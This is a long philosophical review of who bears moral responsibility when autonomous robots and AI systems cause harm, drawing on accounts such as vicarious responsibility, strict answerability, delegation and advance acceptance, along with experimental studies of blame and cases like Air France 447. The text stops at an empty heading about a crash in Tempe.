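Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't pour it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have missed something about being parents. Responsibility for what someone or something else does is called vicarious responsibility. Goetze also attributes it to dog owners and to employees of a company that pollutes.

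His explanation is that these people are morally entangled with whoever or whatever caused the harm, meaning it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's begins. The parents' past choices shaped how the child behaves, although the child acted on its own. An entangled person isn't to blame but has reason to do much of what a wrongdoer would have to do. The more central the connection is to who the person is, the stronger the reason. For parents, the reason usually amounts to a duty, while a citizen whose country commits war crimes may have only a weak reason to apologise.

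Engineers are entangled with a learning machine because they chose its training data and its reward and decided when its training was complete. They are also best placed to foresee harm and correct the machine. So the robot dog's engineers owe the family an apology, an explanation, a robot that walks more safely, and perhaps compensation. Goetze doesn't think strict liability, the legal duty to pay without fault, can replace this, because it doesn't cover how the people involved should treat one another.

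The appeal to identity is the weak point in Goetze's argument because it implies that an engineer who works only for the salary owes the boy less than a colleague who is devoted to robotics, which seems wrong. Goetze could reply that an engineer can be best placed to fix the dog regardless of how they feel about the job. That is a better basis for the duty, but the duty then depends on the engineer's role, and the unclear boundary between agents explains very little.

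### Strict moral answerability

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, offers a more exact rule. A person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The rule is "strict" because it doesn't require fault. Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. All drivers have an obligation to try not to hit people, so he meets both conditions and owes the child's parents an answer. He can simply tell them that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control, but he owes them that answer even if they already know it.

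Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner, a legal philosopher who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who was supposed to take the children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians still requires something of him after the accident. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the family again. Kiener argues that strict answerability best explains this, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement the driver made.

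The rule makes many people answerable for what a machine does. Kiener imagines Carol, who designed a driverless car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software speeds the car up when fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. Together these cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and would be even if twenty other people had contributed. The designer of a faulty backup system that the car never used would not be answerable, because that contribution never took effect.

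Kiener concludes that too many people are responsible for what an AI does, whereas Matthias found that no one is. For the robot dog, the responsible people include the engineers, the testers, the managers who approved the sale and the parents who switched it on. Questioning them all is impractical, but picking out a few seems arbitrary.

Critics may object that answering isn't real responsibility, or that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that there is a gap only where responsibility is needed but absent. The movement of the planets leaves no gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for it. If people reliably answered for the harm they contributed to, he sees no further need for blame unless their answers revealed a fault. This is convincing when an accident is nobody's fault. But the boy's parents may need money for his treatment as well as an explanation, and a company can easily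 say that it did its best.

### The dog's owner

With real dogs, people avoid Kiener's dilemma by turning to the owner first. Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* compares autonomous weapons to dogs, and *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of an ethics tool for British defence projects, applies the comparison to military AI. If a dog unexpectedly attacks someone, its owner or handler has to answer for it, even though nobody told it to attack. The trainer or breeder may also face questions. If the authorities destroy the dog, they do so to protect the public, not to punish the animal.

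Another example in the tool is a person looking after a neighbour's dog, with a note from the neighbour about its meals and favourite toy. The sitter is accountable for what the dog does, but the neighbour is too if the note didn't mention that the dog hates postmen. A mall that rents a robot with too little information in its manual is in much the same position as the sitter.

The comparison with dog owners supports a duty to explain and usually to pay, but blame only for carelessness. We blame an owner who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground. If a lead in good condition snaps, we don't blame the owner, but we still expect them to apologise and offer to cover the costs.

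Sebastian Köhler makes a similar comparison with trained dogs in *Instrumental Robots*. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) objects that the comparison covers only supervised machines. The objection is not decisive, because owners still answer for pet dogs that roam the house while nobody is watching.

A bigger problem is how much control the maker keeps over a robot. Most dog owners know their dog's habits and can often tell when it is about to snap. A robot's owner knows roughly what is in the manual, and the maker can change the robot's gait overnight with an update, which no breeder can do to a dog. A flaw in a policy is also present in every robot that runs it, unlike one dog's bad habit.

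The comparison therefore gives an odd result for the robot dog. The parents, as owners, would have to answer to their own son, while the company that could prevent the next accident would only face questions. The comparison works better for a patrol robot that knocks over a passer-by, because the deployer chose the place and the victim had no part in the decision.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's theory has the same difficulty. They argue that a machine has no right of its own to move freely among people. Its user lends it that right and so takes on the duty to compensate anyone it harms. If the manufacturer has done its job properly, the user alone is responsible. That may be reasonable when the user is an army or a taxi company, but here the boy's family would have to compensate him.

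### Delegation

Zoë Porter, who later led the work on the accident framework described earlier, thinks using an autonomous machine is a form of delegation. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people who delegate cannot use their loss of control as an excuse, because losing control is part of delegating. For example, a manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer controls which room the assistant picks.

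Porter identifies three features of delegation: somebody starts the task, the machine takes a person's place in it, and people authorise the machine to do so. Starting an activity isn't enough to make someone responsible for the harm that results. For example, a person who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if a ball knocks out a fielder. But people who authorise a substitute let it act in their name, so the harm it does is as attributable to them as if they had done it themselves. This applies to the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the machine and the developers who set its limits.

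Calling harm "attributable" to people means only that others may judge them for it. People escape blame if they were not negligent, they considered moral questions such as who bears the risk, and the machine's purpose is good enough to justify that risk. Porter imagines Jacinta, whose driverless car takes her to the supermarket. A child runs out from behind parked cars, shadows delay the sensors, and the car signals Jacinta to take over too late for her to do anything. By this standard, Jacinta is to blame because convenience does not justify the risk. A care home that uses lifting robots to help residents and spare its staff exhausting work would have a much better case.

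Porter's account is the harshest of those that don't depend on an agreement. It in effect lowers the threshold for fault. Because a toy dog exists for amusement, its makers, the parents and any regulator that approved it would be to blame for the boy's injured wrist, however careful they had been. But parents who buy their son a bicycle also expose him to injury for the sake of his amusement, and we don't blame them when he falls off.

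One objection is that people also drive themselves to the supermarket for convenience, and nobody blames a careful driver for an unavoidable accident. Porter answers that delegation imposes a different kind of risk, because the machine may fail in ways a person wouldn't, and no human may be able to step in. That justifies demanding more evidence before people use such a car. But if the car hits fewer children than Jacinta would, she has a good moral reason to use it, and blaming her for the remaining accidents makes little sense. Porter's case for attributing the harm to the people who delegated is much stronger than her standard for blaming them.

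### Advance acceptance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, base responsibility entirely on a person's agreement to answer for the machine, which none of the accounts above requires. They accept Sparrow's reasons for not punishing a truly autonomous weapon or its programmers. But they argue that a president or general could sign a "blank check", accepting the blame or praise for whatever the robots do, even with no other link to the particular act. Signing would be a condition of holding the office, in return for its prestige. They compare the signer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the conduct of the officers under her.

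The person who signs for the robots has to be well informed and free to refuse. If someone forces her to sign, that person is arguably responsible instead. If nobody is willing to sign, the robots should not be used. The penalty the signer accepts is severe, and could include loss of rank, a fine or prison.

In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the scheme to all autonomous robots, so that whoever activates one must first vouch for it publicly. They expect this to make people train robots for longer or leave them switched off. They respond to the worry that useful robots would go unused by arguing that less autonomous ones could provide most or all of the benefits.

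An executive might sign to accept responsibility for the robot dog before the first sale, or the parents might sign before they first switch it on. Champagne has since written that companies should publicly accept real consequences, which favours having the executive sign. However, the scheme is meant for robots with autonomy resembling free will, which the toy lacks, so it fits this case poorly. If nobody signed, Champagne and Tonkens think it would be unjust to pick someone afterwards, so the boy would have nobody to hold responsible under the scheme.

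| Account | Who answers for the robot dog | What they owe | Are they to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral entanglement | Mainly its engineers | Apology, explanation, a safer gait, perhaps compensation | No |
| Strict moral answerability | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against such injuries, including the parents | An answer, sometimes an apology | Only if the answers reveal a fault |
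| Dog-owner comparison | The parents first, with questions for the maker | Explanation, usually payment | Only if they were careless |
| Delegation | Developers, parents and any regulator that approved it | Acceptance of others' moral judgement | Yes, because amusement doesn't justify the risk |
| Advance acceptance | Whoever signed beforehand, otherwise nobody | Acceptance of blame and punishment | Yes, by agreement |

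### Is the signer a scapegoat?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the blank check a form of scapegoating, because it blames whoever holds the highest office when nobody is really responsible. They add that it can't apply to ordinary car owners, who hold no such office. The 2023 version can cover car owners because it lets anyone who activates a robot vouch for it. Champagne and Tonkens reply to the scapegoating charge by saying that other people choose a scapegoat, and do so after the harm. They also reject choosing someone beforehand without her consent, which they call framing, and letting someone volunteer afterwards, which they call martyrdom. The signer volunteers beforehand, while she can still keep the robot switched off.

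This answers the charge that the choice is arbitrary. But Kiener, whom they quote, objects that nobody can fittingly blame someone who is not at fault, whatever that person has declared. They reply that the signer is connected to the harm because the robot would never have run without her. That is equally true of someone who switches on a robot without signing anything, so the connection comes from the decision to release the robot, and the signature adds only a promise.

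A person can take on a duty by promising to. For example, a parent who vouches for a grown child by guaranteeing the child's mortgage has to pay if the child doesn't, but nobody thinks the parent is the one who defaulted. Someone could accept a real duty to explain or repair in the same way. Guilt doesn't transfer like this. No court would let a willing parent serve a grown child's prison sentence, and a signer who goes to prison for a robot's act when she did nothing wrong is a scapegoat, even if she agreed to it and was well paid.

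Whether the signer can stop the release matters more than whether she is paid. An executive with that power can demand more tests before she signs. But an operator is a paid scapegoat if a rental firm's contract makes him answer for whatever the robot does while his boss chooses the routine and the venue. Champagne and Tonkens insist on free consent, but they also count taking a job with clearly defined duties as acceptance, which would make it easy for a firm to write such a contract.

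Kiener suggests a better use for the signature. If many people are already answerable, one of them can volunteer by signing, and it is then not unjust to turn to her first. Her signature doesn't create her responsibility, because she was already answerable. The boy's parents could question a named executive without having to work out which engineer chose the reward.

### Accepting what nobody can foresee

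A signer may not know whether the dog will do a familiar kind of harm, such as knocking a child over, and the dog may also do a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Champagne and Tonkens say that she accepts both possibilities. But in the same paper they say that an engineer can hardly be blamed for an "unknown-unknown", and they class such harms as accidents. It is hard to see how both claims can be right if she is accepting blame.

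Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that knowing something might go wrong doesn't make a person responsible if it does. A traveller knows that planes sometimes crash, but he isn't responsible for his own death if his plane crashes. The example is weaker than it looks, because the traveller mainly risks his own life, while someone who releases a robot puts other people at risk. They are right, though, that awareness of a risk isn't enough for blame.

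Insurers routinely promise to pay, up to a limit, for events they can't predict in detail. A robot maker could likewise promise an explanation, a repair and the cost of treatment for any injury its robot dog causes, including kinds nobody has imagined. Punishment is harder to accept in advance, because someone who signs without knowing even roughly what she might be punished for can hardly give the informed consent that Champagne and Tonkens require.

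## Whether a robot can be blamed, and whom people blame in experiments

Nearly all of these accounts make a person answer for the robot, because they assume the robot can't be to blame. This assumption is the third premise of Matthias's argument. Several philosophers have challenged it, and in experiments people often blame robots.

### What an agent needs before it can deserve blame

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets out three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge which of its options are right or wrong and act on that judgement. It must have the information it needs to make that judgement, or reasonable access to it. It must also control which option it takes. The first condition matters most with machines, because many things can pursue a goal without being able to judge whether they should. A cat hunting a bird, for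 example, has a goal and acts on what it sees, but nobody thinks it does wrong.

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that a responsible agent must also be able to understand criticism of what it did and either defend itself or change. Sparrow, writing about weapons, added the capacity to suffer punishment.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgement requires feeling. According to an argument summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an agent can't work out what is right without a sense of pleasure and pain, and can't respond to other people's claims unless it understands suffering. A machine trained on many human descriptions of pain might predict accurately what hurts people, but the two sides disagree about whether that would count as understanding. The galloping robot dog took no account of the boy, so it wouldn't qualify as capable of moral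 judgement on either view.

### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided this dispute. In 2004 they proposed that a machine is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. In their account, it is a moral agent if it can do good or harm, and it counts as evil if its actions cross a chosen threshold. Floridi's later *Artificial agents and their moral nature* states that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

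Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, object that this approach judges a machine's moral status by its performance and so hides the people behind it. The objection is partly unfair, because Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility. They can call the robot dog a bad agent without blaming it. But the label then does little more than mark a machine that somebody should fix or switch off. An engineer may find that useful, but it doesn't help the boy's parents decide whom to blame.

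Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, goes further and thinks robots can have real responsibilities. He asks whether a robot acts without anyone directly controlling it, whether its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and whether that behaviour makes sense only if the robot has a responsibility to someone. A robot nurse that seemed to understand its duty to its patients could meet all three conditions, even if it only appeared to have beliefs and was neither conscious nor a person.

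Sullins discusses Selmer Bringsjord's argument that no robot can be a moral agent. Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, which stood for doing right, or to drop it, which stood for doing wrong. PERI did whatever its program determined, and adding a random element would make it less predictable but no freer. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people too, so if Bringsjord is right, people aren't moral agents either.

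That is a fair reply about free will. But a child who has learned not to drop things can also ask why it matters and disagree with the answer, which PERI can't do.

The answer to Sullins's question about intention also depends on how much the observer knows. A shopper may feel that a dancing humanoid meant to kick the boy, while an engineer can explain the kick completely by the recorded motion and the joint angles. Sullins would say that we would see no intentions in people either if we looked only at their muscles. But knowing a person's reasons helps us predict how they will respond to an objection, and the dancing robot does not respond to objections.

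In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every ability a moral agent needs might not be responsible. They use Alfred Mele's theory, on which an agent's history matters as well as its abilities, and they think being engineered undermines a robot's autonomy. Parents also shape their children, so this argument works only if engineering differs from upbringing in a relevant way. The most plausible difference is that children can grow up to reject what they were taught, so a robot that could do the same would be much harder to exclude from responsibility.

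### Tools and partners

The simplest view is that a robot is a tool, and the people who make and use it are responsible for what it does. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an autonomous system may have no operator and no identifiable maker. They imagine software that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. A humanoid is less likely to keep running this way, because somebody has to charge, repair and transport it. Kropp and Renner similarly argue in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* that a robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it.

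A more common objection is that tools don't choose what to do. To answer this, Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* compares robots with trained dogs, which also choose their movements. People still have rules for using dogs as instruments. For example, a person who sells a guard dog must train it for the job, make sure the buyer can control it and explain the dangers. Köhler thinks robot designers should meet even stricter standards.

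Nyholm prefers to think of robots as junior partners. He compares a child playing with toys to a child raking leaves because a parent asked. The parent watches in both cases, but only the raking is a joint activity, since the parent set the goal. If an adult gets a child to carry the gun in a bank robbery and supervises the child, the adult is responsible even though the child does most of the work. A driverless car similarly pursues goals people have given it, supervised by people who can stop or change it.

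Nyholm would work out which people are responsible by asking who is supervising the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. These may be different people. For example, the passenger chooses the destination, while the company keeps updating the car and decides how it drives. In February 2016 one of Google's cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. Three months later a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, and Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm doesn't try to settle how to divide responsibility when a car serves both its owner and its maker.

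Köhler denies that such cars are partners at all. He uses Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for two people to go for a walk together:

1. Each intends that they walk together.
2. Each intends this partly because the other does, and by way of plans that fit together.
3. Both of them know all this.

A car can take its passenger home without meeting any of these conditions. It only has to head for the address, while the passenger uses it to get there. Even if one partner had authority over the other, they would still need a shared intention.

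Köhler is right about what acting together involves, but this makes little difference to who is responsible. The adult in the bank robbery would be just as much to blame if the child thought it was a game. Köhler points out that Nyholm's questions are the ones people would ask about a faulty instrument.

Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, asks whether a machine could take a share of the responsibility. Adults usually bear more responsibility than children because they can foresee more and have more ways to intervene. Machines now surpass people in some of these respects. A person may react too slowly to stop a robot and may not know what it is about to do. That is a good reason to excuse the person for that moment, but it isn't a reason to blame the robot, since a falling rock can also be too fast to stop and we don't blame the rock.

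### The comparison with companies

List's case that machines could be responsible starts from companies, which people already blame. He uses Philip Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized with its doors open. The inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Pettit and List would hold the company responsible as well as the individuals. A well-run company can meet the three conditions, since it has committees that judge what is permissible and procedures for acting on their judgements. Outsiders can challenge it with reasons, and it can answer or change course. List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet the conditions too.

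The obvious objection is that a company can respond to reasons only because it consists of people who can. List replies that the organisation only has to respond, by whatever means, and that a machine would need some other mechanism. This shows that a responsible machine is possible, though List accepted in 2021 that none existed.

Machines have since become much better at discussing morality. Cheng and Zhang mention research in which people rated a language model's moral answers as more virtuous than human ones. A humanoid with such a model could discuss sensibly whether to kick near children. But if its legs run on a separate policy that only copies recorded movements, the discussion has no effect on the kick. List's first condition requires an agent to act on its judgements as well as make them, so the language model would have to be able to stop the movement policy. Even then, somebody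 would have to show that the robot understood its reasons and wasn't just producing plausible sentences.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. That seems right for most robots. For example, a speed limit and a good braking test would protect pedestrians from a delivery robot better than trying to teach it ethics.

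### The relational view

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take a relational view, on which a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it. They think it is a mistake to look for the right abilities inside the machine, because we can't see into other people's minds either, and in practice we rely on how they appear and how they treat us. Coeckelbergh wants to make room for artificial agents in moral discussion without denying that humans are special.

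Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describe the debate between this view and the search for inner properties. The debate is mostly about whether people owe robots moral consideration. Gunkel's best-known example, which Leibo and colleagues retell, is of American soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq who gave names and promotions to the Packbot robots in their units. The soldiers risked their lives to protect the robots and mourned them when they were destroyed, even though they knew the robots couldn't suffer.

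Such attachments are real, but a company can produce them on purpose. Leibo and colleagues point out that developers decide how humanlike a machine seems and have commercial reasons to make it seem more so. If people's reactions were enough to make a robot responsible, the maker could reduce its own share of the blame by giving the robot a sad face and a good apology. Nyholm and colleagues imagine a care robot that gives an elderly woman bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company refers them to the small print, which says she used the robot at her own risk. The robot seemed like a companion but can't respond to its mistake as a companion should.

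Cheng and Zhang defend a relational view that avoids this problem. They think that an encounter with a robot can call on people to act responsibly, but that the responsibility always stays with people. Their view doesn't involve blaming the robot, so it doesn't support the idea that a robot can deserve blame.

### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

P. F. Strawson gave the most developed account of blame as part of human relationships. He called emotions such as resentment "reactive attitudes" because they respond to the good or ill will other people show us. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, uses this idea to test whether it makes sense to be angry with a machine.

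Tollon imagines that a man spills coffee on Liana, who is sitting next to him on a plane. If turbulence caused it, he has an excuse, because the spill isn't evidence of his attitude to her. If he smirks and pours it over her, she has good reason to resent him. An exemption, unlike an excuse, applies when someone is the wrong kind of agent to blame, such as a small child. People then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means they manage or train the agent without thinking that it deserves blame. For example, a parent may punish a toddler to teach it something.

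Tollon argues that existing AI systems are exempt in three ways, following David Shoemaker's distinction between kinds of responsibility:

- **Attributability** concerns character. We look down on someone whose act shows what they care about, but a machine cares about nothing, and any values it has come from the people who designed and deployed it.
- **Answerability** concerns judgement. A machine can supply a technical explanation of what it did, but it can't justify it.
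- **Accountability** concerns regard for others. Resentment is fitting when someone has failed to take our interests into account, and a machine can't weigh interests in this way.

One could object to the last point that a driverless car does give weight to a pedestrian's safety, since it brakes for her. But Tollon's remark about values suggests that the engineers, not the car, decided how much her safety should count. If they gave it too little weight, her anger at them is fitting.

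Tollon accepts that people may stay angry with a machine even when they know it makes no sense. But if responsibility depends on our practices, as Strawson thought, a change in those practices might seem to make robots responsible. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) starts from actual practice to question the near-consensus that robots can't be responsible. Tollon would reply that Strawson's practices include standards for when an emotion is fitting, and that it makes no sense to take revenge on a broken phone, even if throwing it at the wall makes someone feel better.

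### Giving a robot legal standing

The law can make something pay without deciding whether it deserves blame, as it does with companies. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. Supporters hoped robots could then have their own insurance and be liable for harm.

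Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate. A machine could be subject to sanctions, for instance, without having a vote. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did, though nobody thinks the ship is guilty. This is useful when the ship is in the harbour but its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an autonomous agent's money or shut down its software. Leibo and colleagues think sanctions could deter other agents, remove a faulty one or correct it, and might also satisfy victims who want to see something punished. For agents whose owner is known, they suggest a fund like the Roman *peculium*, which a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings.

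The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should build military robots that respond to criticism and blame, and that punishing such a robot wouldn't be absurd even if it can't feel pain. But a humanoid with a fixed policy can't learn from a penalty, and confiscating the robot would cost its owner money without correcting other robots running the same policy.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers wanted legal personhood for robots to escape responsibility. List replies that directors and managers can still be responsible for what a company does, and the same could be true of people who make or run a robot. That depends on how the law is written. The *peculium* capped what the Roman owner had to pay at the value of the fund. Suppose the robot that injured the girl in Xiangyang had been a legal person with a fund of 20,000 yuan. If the law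 allowed no claim beyond the fund, her family could not have obtained the 150,000 yuan they wanted, even if they had won in court.

Leibo and colleagues also note that a software agent under sanction might copy itself and take a new identity, much as the owners of an indebted company may close it and start another. Their case is strongest for software with no owner. A robot in a mall usually has an owner, an operator and a maker whom a court can find, so making the robot a legal person would do little except give them a way to limit what they pay.

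### Whom people blame

In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie misjudged the student's score in a game, which cost the student a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, the students held it more accountable than they would a vending machine but less than they would a person. The researchers had planned the mistake, so any blame for the lost prize belonged to them.

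In their 2021 study, Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people a written story in which a human, a group such as a company, or a robot knowingly risked serious harm. People blamed all three to a similar degree. They also said that the robot knew about the risk, and mostly declined to say that it "knew" only metaphorically. So people may already compare robots with companies, as List does, although they don't seem to require the same abilities.

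Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense the danger of letting the humans responsible escape blame, but this explanation would need its own test.

One explanation for such blame is that people see robots as having minds. Kawai and colleagues (2023) had people play a repeated game for money against a human, a robot or a computer, then asked who was responsible for a disappointing payout. Players who credited the robot with more ability to feel held it more responsible, but the study found no such link for the computer. Cheng and Zhang cite this study as evidence that people blame robots because they attribute human-like minds to them. It is weak evidence of a cause, since the researchers measured how players saw the robot but didn't manipulate those perceptions. Players who were annoyed with the robot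 may have come to see more of a mind in it.

The robot's apparent autonomy also matters, but the results conflict. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot almost as much as its human teammate when they thought it was autonomous, but about as little as the surroundings when they thought it wasn't. Another study, however, found that people held a human, computer or robot partner more responsible when it seemed to have less agency. How a company describes its robot could therefore affect how much people blame the robot, but nobody can yet reliably predict whether making it sound more autonomous would increase or reduce that blame.

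Stedtler and Leventi argue, without an experiment of their own, that a robot's apparent gender affects how people react to its mistakes, and that these reactions could carry over to humans. In one study they cite, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. In another, men liked male robots but not female ones when the robots refused morally questionable commands. These studies measured liking, and people can dislike a robot without blaming it. Still, the findings give a reason to doubt that people react only to what a robot did. If people are also enforcing expectations about how women should behave, their reactions are poor evidence of what anyone deserves.

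Even if people consistently blamed robots, that wouldn't show that robots deserve blame. The experiments can show when people blame robots and how appearance or wording affects their judgments, which matters to a company writing an accident statement or a lawyer addressing a jury. The worry that blaming the robot protects its makers is plausible but needs more direct evidence, since people may blame both. A good test would compare how much people blame the maker when they can also blame the robot with how much they blame the maker when they can't.

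Sometimes people blame the nearest human instead. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people put more blame on whichever one it was. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that juries who think this way may react too weakly to faulty software, so leaving safety standards to the courts could fail to make such cars safe.

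## Human control, and supervisors blamed for what they could not control

Many real machines share control with a person, like the cars in Awad and colleagues' experiments. Companies and governments often promise that this person stays in charge, but the promise means little if the person can't do anything useful, and it does harm if the person then takes the blame.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments adopted it before anyone had defined it in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a definition that also covers civilian machines, with two conditions they call tracking and tracing. They think a person doesn't have to be present when the machine acts, and that presence alone isn't enough, since the person may only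 press a button whenever a light comes on.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and asks what would happen if the facts were different. Applied to a robot that ought to stop for children, it has two parts:

- If a child were in the way, the robot would stop.
- If no child were in the way, it would carry on.

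Both have to be true in a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results but failed when someone showed it a husky in the snow.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

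The tracking and tracing conditions adapt a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Tracking extends the first requirement to a machine, and tracing extends the second.

The humanoid that kicked a boy in Linyi fails the tracking condition. Everyone there had a reason not to hurt him, but nothing in the routine could respond to that reason. The robot may still have met the tracing condition if a manager at the rental firm knew that it couldn't stop partway through a kick and that people would blame the manager for an injury.

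A hospital delivery robot might give way to patients and cope well with everything on its ward, so that tracking holds. Its engineers may know that it can't detect glass doors but assume the hospital will answer for where it goes, while the ward manager accepts that she answers for it but thinks it can see everything. Tracing then fails because nobody both knows the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for it. Even if nothing has gone wrong yet, nobody is likely to object when the hospital moves the robot to a ward with glass doors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with programmers and military commanders.

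The definition of tracking leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a crude weapon is under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack and it does what she wants. They accept this because control doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and there is at least somebody to blame. But the definition would also let a company claim that its robot tracks human reasons when those reasons are only the company's own. The tracking condition is much more useful where a public authority has settled which reasons are relevant. For driverless cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant reasons include all the rules of the road.

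### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Tracing also depends on psychology, because people have to be able and motivated to do the job they accept. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is difficult for supervisors. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, including noticing rare failures and taking over when they happen. But people lose skills they don't practise, and their attention drifts when nothing is happening. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, because the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to look.

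Later research supports her. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites studies in which pilots became less aware of what was going on and their skills faded as automation increased. The time automation freed did not generally lead them to think about more important things.

Late handovers add a further problem, because a supervisor who has to take over in an emergency must work out what is happening, decide what to do and then do it. A car at 40 miles per hour travels more than 50 metres in three seconds. Google's self-driving project decided that it couldn't reasonably solve this problem and gave up on cars that handed the hardest situations to a human.

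### The moral crumple zone

In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions.

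The stall warnings made the situation worse. Once the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the computer resumed calling out "STALL". The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators named several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the plane's systems. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing problem only in the second half of its story, where it also said that Airbus had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

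Elish finds another cause in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Flight 447's autopilot did what its certificate required, so the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have failed. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

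It isn't obvious that the pilots were blameless. Elish herself writes that they should have had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall. Her case is better evidence that other people escaped blame than that the pilots deserved none.

She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The blame went to the manufacturer instead of the technicians, whose only sign that anything was wrong was that patients felt pain. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident is in the news at once and an operator was visibly in a position to act.

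### The crash in Tempe

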